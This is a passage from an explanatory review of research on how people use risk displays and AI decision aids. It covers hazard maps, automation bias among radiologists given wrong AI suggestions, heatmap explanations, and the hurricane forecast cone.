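Format alone explains the icon results and the effect of lightness, because the stated risk was the same in each comparison. Specificity explains the ash results. Specificity and the position of the house together explain the gap between maps and text when the ranges were wide. Time pressure explains only the reversal in Cheong's experiments, where people did well enough with text until they had to hurry.

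The Sandia data don't support the obvious explanation that text takes longer to use. Matzen and Tuft found that people without a time limit usually answered fastest with text, and most preferred text or liked both formats equally. In the icon study, every format took about two seconds on average, so a five-second limit would have left most people enough time. Cheong's text may have been harder to understand than a single range, or hurry may affect how people weigh a probability more than how they read it.

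The effect of time pressure may also depend on the type of map. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* describes an eye-tracking study in which 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand read hazard maps for an imaginary eruption. Under time pressure, maps that merged all the hazards into zones from low to high could lead to more cautious decisions than maps that outlined each hazard separately. The merged maps could also get less visual attention.

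Reading a map slowly may even help people choose safer routes. In a later experiment, Cheong and colleagues asked 58 students to plan a delivery route through a flooding road network, using six styles of map and no text version. With the less popular styles, students tended to answer more slowly and choose safer routes. The researchers suggest that people pay closer attention to a map that takes effort to read. If so, a tight deadline would remove that benefit, and a format that does best in an unhurried test could be a poor choice for an emergency.

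## How often do people follow a single output that is wrong?

In the wildfire games, each decision came with either a sentence or a map. Radiologists usually have more to go on, because they can check the tool's category, score or suggestion against the whole image, which is on the screen beside it. How often they follow a wrong output varies widely between experiments. Wrong output barely changed the readings of senior neuroradiologists looking for aneurysms. Six breast radiologists in a study led from Milan followed wrong advice in about a third of cases, and the share was probably higher in a mammography experiment led from Cologne.

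These experiments can't show whether a map would have led to better decisions, because they don't vary the form of the output. A mammogram is also raw evidence, unlike a perfusion map, which the software calculates.

### A suggested route on a weather map

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer for changing an aircraft's route mid-flight. One monitor showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed fuel, arrival times and turbulence along the route.

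Ten pilots used each of three designs. With the simplest, the pilot drew routes on the map and the computer calculated the fuel and timing. The second also let the pilot set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them. The most automated design did all this and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

The computer relied on a point prediction, searching for routes as if the weather forecast were certain. In one of the four test cases, this led it to propose a route that was poor for anyone who allowed for error in the forecast. The pilots had what they needed to reject it. In another case, a pilot drawing his own route reasoned that a storm "could move a little further south" than forecast and left extra room.

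*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one of the three designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. This was presumably the automatic version, which the trap was meant to test. With ten pilots per design, though, "four times as many" could mean four pilots against one. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and the researchers found no apparent relationship between flying experience and performance.

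### Wrong categories in mammography

The best-known radiology experiment came three decades later. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

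| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader therefore rated two or three of the 12 misleading cases correctly, and a very experienced reader five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high. The simulated tool had a heatmap that users could switch off, so the category was not its only output.

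The table doesn't show how often people followed wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases the same readers would have got wrong unaided. The 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. Also, choosing the wrong category doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane's group, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before making their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Among those who saw it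 first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it 41.7% of the time and the two most experienced 30.0%, but with such small groups the difference is only suggestive.

### Errors that real tools make

In both mammography experiments, the researchers chose where the errors fell. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) instead used the real mistakes of a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one false alarm, such as a harmless loop in a vessel.

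This design can isolate the effect of a wrong mark, because the same person judges the same vessel with and without it. The three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements without the mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. Among moderately experienced readers, the number of certain judgements fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements both times, which is encouraging, although there were only three of them.

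False alarms from the program misled the inexperienced readers more than anyone else, but these readers still did better overall with it. They found all the aneurysms, up from 69%, while the share of healthy patients they classified correctly fell from 81% to 66%. Their balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, rose from 75% to 83%. False alarms would matter more in ordinary practice because only about 2% of people have such an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues point out that at such rates even a highly accurate test produces more false positives than true positives.

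A tool can also mislead by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

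When the tool raised false alarms, however, the readers did better with it than without it. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided. Only two did so when the tool showed three prompts, none with a score above 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That reluctance would also lower their sensitivity, so the AI may not have caused the full 32-point drop.

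### A risk given as a percentage

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested an output closer to a numerical summary. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read 15 invented breast cases, each with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a percentage. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable percentage and one with a percentage 33 to 80 points higher or lower. Each resident saw only one version of a case.

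Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later, in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Across all cases, residents in their last two years chose correctly 90.7% of the time with a reasonable estimate and 89.3% with a misleading one.

The cases were written descriptions without images, so the residents could not check the number against a scan. The percentage also came with a sentence interpreting the risk, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. In 19.4% of the misleading cases that residents put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the management to fit the AI's estimate, which shows that people can act on a number even when it hasn't changed their assessment.

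### Why experts go along with it

Researchers usually propose anchoring, saved effort or learned trust as the cause, and few experiments can tell them apart.

Anchoring means that the first figure or category a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. To test for it, researchers have to vary whether people see the AI's answer before or after reaching their own, as Pesapane's group did. Radiologists who had already reached their own answer changed it to match a wrong AI almost as often as those who saw the AI first followed it, which suggests that anchoring on the AI's answer was not the main cause. The comparison is a little rough, because some radiologists who saw the AI first would have made the same mistake without it. (Pesapane's group calls the later changes of mind anchoring, which is confusing, since a reader anchored on a first impression would keep it.) Dratsch and colleagues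 always showed the suggestion, and Kim and colleagues always had readers look at the AI's marks first, so neither study can isolate anchoring.

Checking a suggestion can also take less work than starting from nothing. In the flight study, one pilot without automatic suggestions looked first at the radar and the weather fronts, then drew his routes. Another, who already had a suggested route on the screen, began by comparing estimated times. Radiologists often read faster with AI, too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI. Sensitivity was 7% lower, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, was 28% higher.

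Working faster doesn't show that people stopped checking. Kim and colleagues' most experienced readers saved about 36 seconds per scan, but false alarms did not shift their ratings. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. On the cancers that the AI missed, Taib and colleagues' readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. That fits with less searching, but so small a difference can hardly explain the whole fall in sensitivity.

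People may also learn to trust a tool because its early advice is correct. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues first showed readers five correctly marked aneurysms to build trust. Neither study had a comparison group without this introduction, so its effect is unknown. A test of the effect would randomly assign some readers to begin with a mix of right and wrong advice.

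Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, though people don't always know them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents who read mammograms first alone and then with AI why they changed their answers or their confidence. Their reasons for changing a category varied, and included having overlooked a finding and trusting the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason, cited in 83.4% of instances according to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' summary.

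*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to defer to advice.

Some people follow a tool without believing it. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an aneurysm the tool had marked, even if they doubted it was there. A study that counts follow-up scans would record this as over-reliance, although the doctor's judgement of the image had not changed.

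### A null result in prostate MRI

The effects can be small in studies that were not designed around wrong advice. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), six readers assessed scans from 100 patients, 26 of whom had a significant cancer. The readers scored each scan on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion, then immediately looked at the output of a commercial AI program and scored the scan again.

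The readers changed 35 of 600 scores, or about 6%. Residents made 19 of the changes and the two experts made 7. Sensitivity went from 89% to 87% and specificity stayed at 73%, with no significant change in either. Of 15 scores that readers lowered, five belonged to patients with significant cancer. Of eight that they raised from the "unlikely" category, only one did. So 11 of these 23 changes were in the right direction.

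This doesn't contradict the mammography results. Pesapane's one third refers only to cases with wrong advice, while the 6% covers every scan, including those on which the reader and the program already agreed. Ponsiglione and colleagues did not separately report what happened when the program was wrong. Readers who have just committed to a score may also be reluctant to change it. Winkel and colleagues had earlier studied the same software with a break between sessions, and their readers agreed with each other more when they used the AI, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

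### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence from real use comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* brings them together with the trial's earlier reports:

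| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The last row of the table is the most relevant to over-reliance. If readers had stopped looking for cancers that the AI did not mark, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings. Slightly fewer were diagnosed with AI, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

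The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, so it can't show how the AI's output affected any single judgement. It also doesn't report how readers did on the cases the AI got wrong. Over-reliance on the AI could have delayed some women's diagnoses while the programme as a whole found more cancers.

### How both can be true

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how often the tools were wrong. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%, because the researchers had chosen the cases to include many errors. On those cancers, the readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI raises sensitivity by 10 points on the cancers it does mark. If it misses a share m of all cancers, then

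change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × 10 − m × 32

At a miss rate of 35%, the readers lose 4.7 points overall. At 10%, they gain 5.8 points, although they are just as easy to mislead. They break even at a miss rate of about 24%.

The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that readers' detection rate always falls by 32 points on cancers the AI misses. In an experiment where the tool errs in a third of cases, an alert reader may grow suspicious. With a good tool, the same reader may go months without noticing an error and check less and less, so each error could do more harm. But Taib and colleagues' readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they read unaided, so they could lose at most 71 points. If the AI missed 10% of cancers, the readers' overall detection rate would still be 1.9 points higher with it than without it, even if they overlooked every cancer it missed.

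The case mix differs too. Two thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test set had cancer, and half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study were malignant. In the Swedish trial, readers found cancer in about one woman in 170. People may read differently when they expect cancer in half the images, so percentages from these test sets don't carry over to screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that wrong suggestions were far more frequent in Dratsch and colleagues' study (12 in 40) than they are with tools in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

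Simulated errors may also occur on different kinds of cases from real ones. Experimenters can attach a wrong category to an easy mammogram that most radiologists would have rated correctly on their own, whereas real tools seem to make errors partly on the cases that people also get wrong. Without help, Taib and colleagues' readers cleared only 21% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, so they would have made the same mistake as the AI in most of those cases.

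## Does adding a map to the score help?

Adding a heatmap to a score can improve people's decisions, mainly by making them more willing to accept correct predictions. It is less certain whether it also helps them notice wrong ones. In the closest direct test so far, the heatmap helped factory workers catch a tool's errors, but radiologists who had it caught slightly fewer errors than those who had only the score.

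Both results come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned people to see a score either alone or with a heatmap. Everyone could also see the image. No group had the heatmap without the score, and the heatmap was not a predicted field, as a flood map is.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each of 48 workers judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a fault such as a missing component, at about ten seconds per image. A model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it made them.

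In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, an abnormal spot that may be cancer. Seven of the X-rays showed one. The score worked the same way, with values below 90 suggesting a lesion.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
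| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

On its own, the model had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. People who saw only the score did worse on average than the model alone, while people who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the model. The heatmap didn't measurably slow anyone down.

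Most of the improvement came from reduced under-reliance, meaning that people rejected fewer correct predictions. Judging by its accuracy figures, the model was wrong on only five images in each experiment. With the heatmap, the average factory worker accepted about ten more of the 195 correct predictions and overruled about 0.5 more of the five wrong ones. The average radiologist accepted about four more of the 45 correct predictions and overruled about 0.3 fewer of the five wrong ones.

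For the radiologists, the heatmap improved accuracy only on healthy patients. The balanced accuracies imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with the heatmap, compared with 68% without it, which would spare some patients a needless CT scan. They found the same share of lesions with or without the heatmap, so it didn't make them less likely to miss a cancer.

### Why the heatmap exposed errors only on the circuit boards

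The difference in error-catching may be partly due to chance. All the radiologists saw the same five wrong predictions, so one unusually persuasive heatmap could explain the decline from 57.7% to 50.8%, and a different set of X-rays might have reversed it. The workers' improvement also depends on just five boards. The article reports a significance test for that improvement but not for the radiologists' decline.

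If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that a suspected fault on a circuit board is easier to check than a suspected lesion on a chest X-ray. The factory heatmap marked places where a board deviated from a faultless one, so it showed the location of a possible fault more directly than most explanation heatmaps do. A worker can look at the red patch and see whether a component is missing or there is only a speck of dust, which Senoner and colleagues mention as one cause of wrong predictions. A radiologist who looks at a red patch over a lung may find a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and often can't tell which from the X-ray.

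This fits a small study of radiologists who used AI to stage cancer, or classify how far it had spread. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, image-based explanations helped the radiologists spot errors about individual lesions, which they could check on the scan. The explanations helped little with errors in how the system derived a stage from the lesions, because that step has no location in the image.

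The type of error also matters. The lung model missed two of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, an average of 6.3 out of seven, so they must have caught most of the model's misses even without a heatmap. Most of the wrong predictions they accepted were therefore false alarms. A heatmap can make a false alarm more convincing by showing the reader where to look for something suspicious.

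The models also differed in accuracy, with errors on 2.5% of the boards and 10% of the X-rays. Radiologists who saw only the score rejected more than a quarter of the model's correct predictions, so they were not simply deferring to it. With the heatmap, radiologists accepted more of both the correct and the wrong predictions, and the share of wrong ones they accepted rose from 42.3% to 49.2%. The heatmap made the workers better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but mostly just led the radiologists to agree with the model more often.

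Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help because domain experts could check the model against their own knowledge. But when they repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 for the factory workers. The untrained participants had little knowledge to check the model against, so much of the benefit may come just from knowing where to look.

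### Marks on X-rays when the advice is correct

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 222 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis. The advice was always correct. On some X-rays, a mark showed where the proposed condition was visible.

The marks raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. With marks, the other physicians did about as well as the radiologists. The radiologists also seemed to benefit on the hardest case, so the marks may help anyone who would otherwise struggle to find the abnormality.

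The marks hardly changed the physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. But the advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether the physicians would have caught an error. Senoner and colleagues also object that the experts' marks are only a stand-in for a real model's heatmap, which can be less tidy.

The kind of explanation can matter even when the advice is the same. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 American physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the region the advice was based on, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians shown the box were correct 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those shown the typical X-ray. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 24% and 26%, which was not a significant difference. Physicians shown the box also followed the advice more quickly, whether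 it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

### More confidence in skin diagnoses

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that were easier to interpret than a heatmap. Clinicians had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They worked first alone, then with an AI model's diagnosis, and finally with both a diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and outlined them on the image.

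| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The clinicians had averaged 66.2% without help, so the diagnosis itself made a clear difference. The explanation added less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Overall agreement rose by a statistically significant amount. Agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, as it did for Senoner's radiologists, but that rise was not statistically significant.

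Confidence changed much more than accuracy. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%. Chanda and colleagues present these results as a step towards using such systems in clinics, and they may be right. But a doctor's added confidence helps the patient only if the doctor is also right more often, or was not confident enough before. The order of the phases was fixed, so some of the added confidence might come from practice.

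Experience seemed to have the opposite effect from the one in Gaube's results. Clinicians who regularly took part in discussions of skin images gained most from the explanations, while the group whose accuracy fell most when given explanations rarely examined skin in this way. A person needs some training to judge whether black dots at the edge of a lesion are really there and matter, whereas a mark on an X-ray can help by pointing to the right place.

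### Mammogram readers who could choose what to see

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of radiologists who had different amounts of information about the same suggested BI-RADS categories. One group could see only the suggestion. Another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a chart of how features such as a lump's shape had contributed to the suggestion. The number of diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

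The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, usually before the suggestion. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that radiologists prefer explanations that resemble the images they already work with.

Across the whole project, which also tested whether videos praising or criticising AI changed decisions, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. This resembles the pattern in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. The lack of a difference between the information groups is weak evidence that heatmaps have no effect, because the 92 participants were split into seven groups of about 13. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they may have looked more sensible than a real model's, even where the suggestion was wrong.

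*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* suggests that a figure for the model's certainty can matter more than a heatmap. The study looked at breast findings that are suspicious enough to biopsy but often harmless. A heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, and they rated it the least useful form of help. Accuracy rose by 2.8% when they had both the heatmap and the certainty figure. The certainty figure also had the most influence on whether they would change a diagnosis. The radiologists found the heatmap unintuitive at first because it highlighted the border of a tumour, while they were used to examining the tumour itself.

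### Other trials of explanations

More recent experiments have not settled the question. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual order by showing a heatmap first, then the model's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The participants were 94 radiographers and students, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them, and they looked for fractures and other problems in arms and hands. The feedback helped except when the model was wrong and, among students, when the patient had an injury or disease. The researchers deliberately used a model that performed poorly on realistic cases, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Because the heatmap always came first, the study can't show whether the heatmap or the percentage was the better guide.

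In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 participants, mostly physicians, saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each of several types of explanation. They trusted half of the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, and participants rated them low for speed. Participants preferred a box on the image with a written report, but still made a false diagnosis with it 32% of the time. Because each type of explanation was tested on only two cases, the ranking may reflect how hard the cases were.

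The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and combines heatmaps with very different explanations, but it still makes it hard to argue that explanations reliably help.

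### Why agreement between score and heatmap is not a second opinion

The score and the heatmap come from the same model and the same X-ray, so if the model misclassifies a blood vessel as a lesion, both will usually be wrong. A radiologist who sees a high score and then a red patch on the heatmap over a suspicious shadow may still feel that two sources agree.

For some networks, the connection is exact. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in a common type of image classifier, one kind of heatmap is simply a rearrangement of the score. The network gives each location x a value M(x) for the disease in question, and then averages these values over the image:

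score = constant + average of M(x)

The heatmap shows M(x), and the raw score, before the software converts it to a percentage, is the average of M(x) plus a constant. The on-screen heatmap usually hides negative values and rescales the colours, so nobody could recover the exact score from it. Even so, a radiologist who treats the heatmap and the score as separate evidence is counting the same information twice.

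*Correlation neglect* is the tendency to treat pieces of information as independent when they share a source. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study it in a mathematical model of a person who receives advice from an AI. Their example is a physician who adds a test result to an AI recommendation without realising that the recommendation already takes the test into account. They split the benefit of the advice into two parts:

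benefit = value of the new information − loss from using it badly

The second term is zero for an ideal user. If someone counts shared evidence twice, the loss can exceed the value, in which case even informative advice makes decisions worse. This risk is greatest when the AI adds little to what the person already knows.

Their model concerns the overlap between a person and an AI, but the same reasoning should apply to a score and its heatmap, which come from the same AI and overlap much more.

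### How double counting inflates confidence

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a lung lesion. A tool flags 80% of the patients with a lesion and 20% of those without, which makes 80 correct flags and 180 false alarms. So 80 of the 260 flagged patients, or 31%, have a lesion.

Now suppose the tool also displays a red patch over the lung whenever it flags a patient. The patch adds no information about whether there is a lesion, so the chance of one is still 31%. But a doctor might treat the patch as the opinion of a second, independent and equally accurate reader. Two such readers would both flag 64 of the 100 patients with a lesion and 36 of the 900 without, so the doctor would put the chance at 64/(64 + 36), or 64%.

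In terms of odds, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and a flag multiplies them by 80/20 = 4:

counted once: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or 31%

counted twice: 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, or 64%

If a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of a lesion exceeds 50%, the double-counting doctor orders one for all 260 flagged patients, 180 of whom have no lesion. A doctor who counted the evidence correctly would look for more information first.

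The same mistake can make a doctor too relaxed. Of the 740 patients the tool doesn't flag, 20 (2.7%) have a lesion. A doctor who treats the absence of a red patch as independent confirmation would estimate the risk at only 0.7%.

A real heatmap may contain some new information, because many different heatmaps can produce the same score. Suppose the red patch is in a sensible place for 90% of correct flags and 75% of false alarms. A sensible patch then appears with 72 correct flags and 135 false alarms, which raises the chance of a lesion from 31% to 35%. A patch in an absurd place, such as outside the body, lowers the chance from 31% to 15%. In this example, an absurd patch should change the doctor's estimate much more than a sensible one.

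### Do people really count the evidence twice?

No experiment described here directly tests whether people double count a score and a heatmap. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected correlation between several sources, and a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions sometimes worsened radiologists' diagnoses. In Chanda's study, participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is what double counting would produce. But practice or a clearer display could have the same effect, and Gaube's physicians did not become noticeably more confident when they saw marks.

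A mammography study shows how easily a score and a map can repeat each other. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists saw an overall score and marks on suspicious places. The overall score was the highest score in any of the images, and a mark appeared only if the score was at least 10%. A very low score and an image without marks therefore gave readers the same information. With the AI's output, the readers dropped 168 of their earlier suspicions and added six new ones. About two thirds of the dropped suspicions concerned healthy women, so much of this was an improvement. After their joint discussions, however, the readers missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had found without it, and found 16 only with it. No group saw the score alone, so it is unknown whether the absence of marks added to the reassurance.

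Chapagai and colleagues studied how much a heatmap adds to a score by analysing more than 300,000 decisions for each of two models, using X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, relative to the area the chest covered, and tested whether this measure could separate correct flags from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the heatmap measure reached 0.48 for one model at the hospital that supplied the training images, while the distance between that model's score and its decision threshold reached 0.65.

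On the Vietnamese images, the same model's heatmaps did better, at 0.62, but the distance from the threshold still did best, at 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved the result by more than 0.011. Of that model's flags on the Vietnamese images, 57% were false alarms. Keeping only the half with scores farthest from the threshold reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced it to 50%.

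This test covers only one way to summarise a heatmap and involved no human readers. A radiologist can check whether a red patch has a lesion under it, which is more demanding than checking whether the patch lies on the chest. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI gave one breast cancer a probability of only 0.087, although its heatmap highlighted an area overlapping the lesion. A reader who would have dismissed the case by trusting the number might have found the cancer by examining the highlighted area.

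## Can a map mislead as much as a number?

A map can mislead people even when the forecast behind it is sound. The clearest evidence comes from hurricane track displays. People mistake the width of the forecast area for the size of the storm, and the edge of that area for the limit of the danger. They also give too much weight to a single track that crosses the place they care about. The experiments compare different kinds of map, and none includes a group that saw only a number, so they can't show whether a number would have misled people less.

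### How forecasters draw the cone

The US forecast cone shows where the centre of a tropical storm or hurricane will probably travel over the next five days. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* describes the method. Forecasters predict the position of the storm's centre at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead and put an imaginary circle around each position. Each circle is just large enough to contain two thirds of the agency's errors in forecasts that far ahead over the previous five years. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the predicted track. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours, 95 (176 km) at three days and 200 (370 km) at five days.

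The cone's width comes from past forecasts, so every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same circles, whether or not the models predict similar paths for it. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) stress that the cone doesn't represent the storm's size, its strength or the area it may damage. Dangerous winds can reach far outside the cone.

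The two-thirds figure is a choice, and it affects the map much as the 6-second limit affects a perfusion volume. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, describes it as a compromise. A much wider cone would miss fewer storms, but more people would be inside a cone year after year, perhaps without being harmed.

The standard cone changed modestly in 2026. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026), the map now marks storm watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast, and most of the Atlantic circles are slightly smaller than in 2025. The agency also issued a second, experimental cone with each forecast and invited comments until 30 November, according to its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* page.

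The experimental cone uses ellipses because forecasts of a storm's speed and direction have errors of different sizes. A hurricane that follows the predicted path exactly, but half a day late, can be outside the circle for each hour without ever leaving the cone. Four or five days ahead, most of the error is in the storm's speed. The agency treated the two errors separately, so it could aim to include the storm's centre 90% of the time, mainly by making the cone longer.

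### Hurricane Charley and the centre line

In 2004, the map also had a thin black line down the middle of the cone, marking the most likely track. For most of the time Hurricane Charley was active that August, the line reached the Florida coast near Tampa Bay. Less than three hours before landfall, the storm shifted slightly east and came ashore further south, near Fort Myers.

The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment Hurricane Charley, August 9-15, 2004* (2006) confirms that the landfall area had been inside the cone for almost four days and under a hurricane warning for almost 23 hours. Many residents still felt they had not had time to prepare. Betty Morrow, a social scientist on the assessment team, interviewed about 100 people in Fort Myers and nearby Punta Gorda. Over 90% said that, until it was too late to act, they had heard the hurricane would hit Tampa, not them. The chief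 meteorologist of a Tampa television station told the team that viewers "see the graphic on the air and just focus on that".

The assessment concludes that people followed the line and ignored the cone. That is plausible, but the interviews took place after the disaster, and the agency had an interest in showing that its forecast was right. Some residents may never have looked at the map, since "it's going to Tampa" is easy to pass on by word of mouth. Either way, residents seem to have relied on a point prediction when a range was available.

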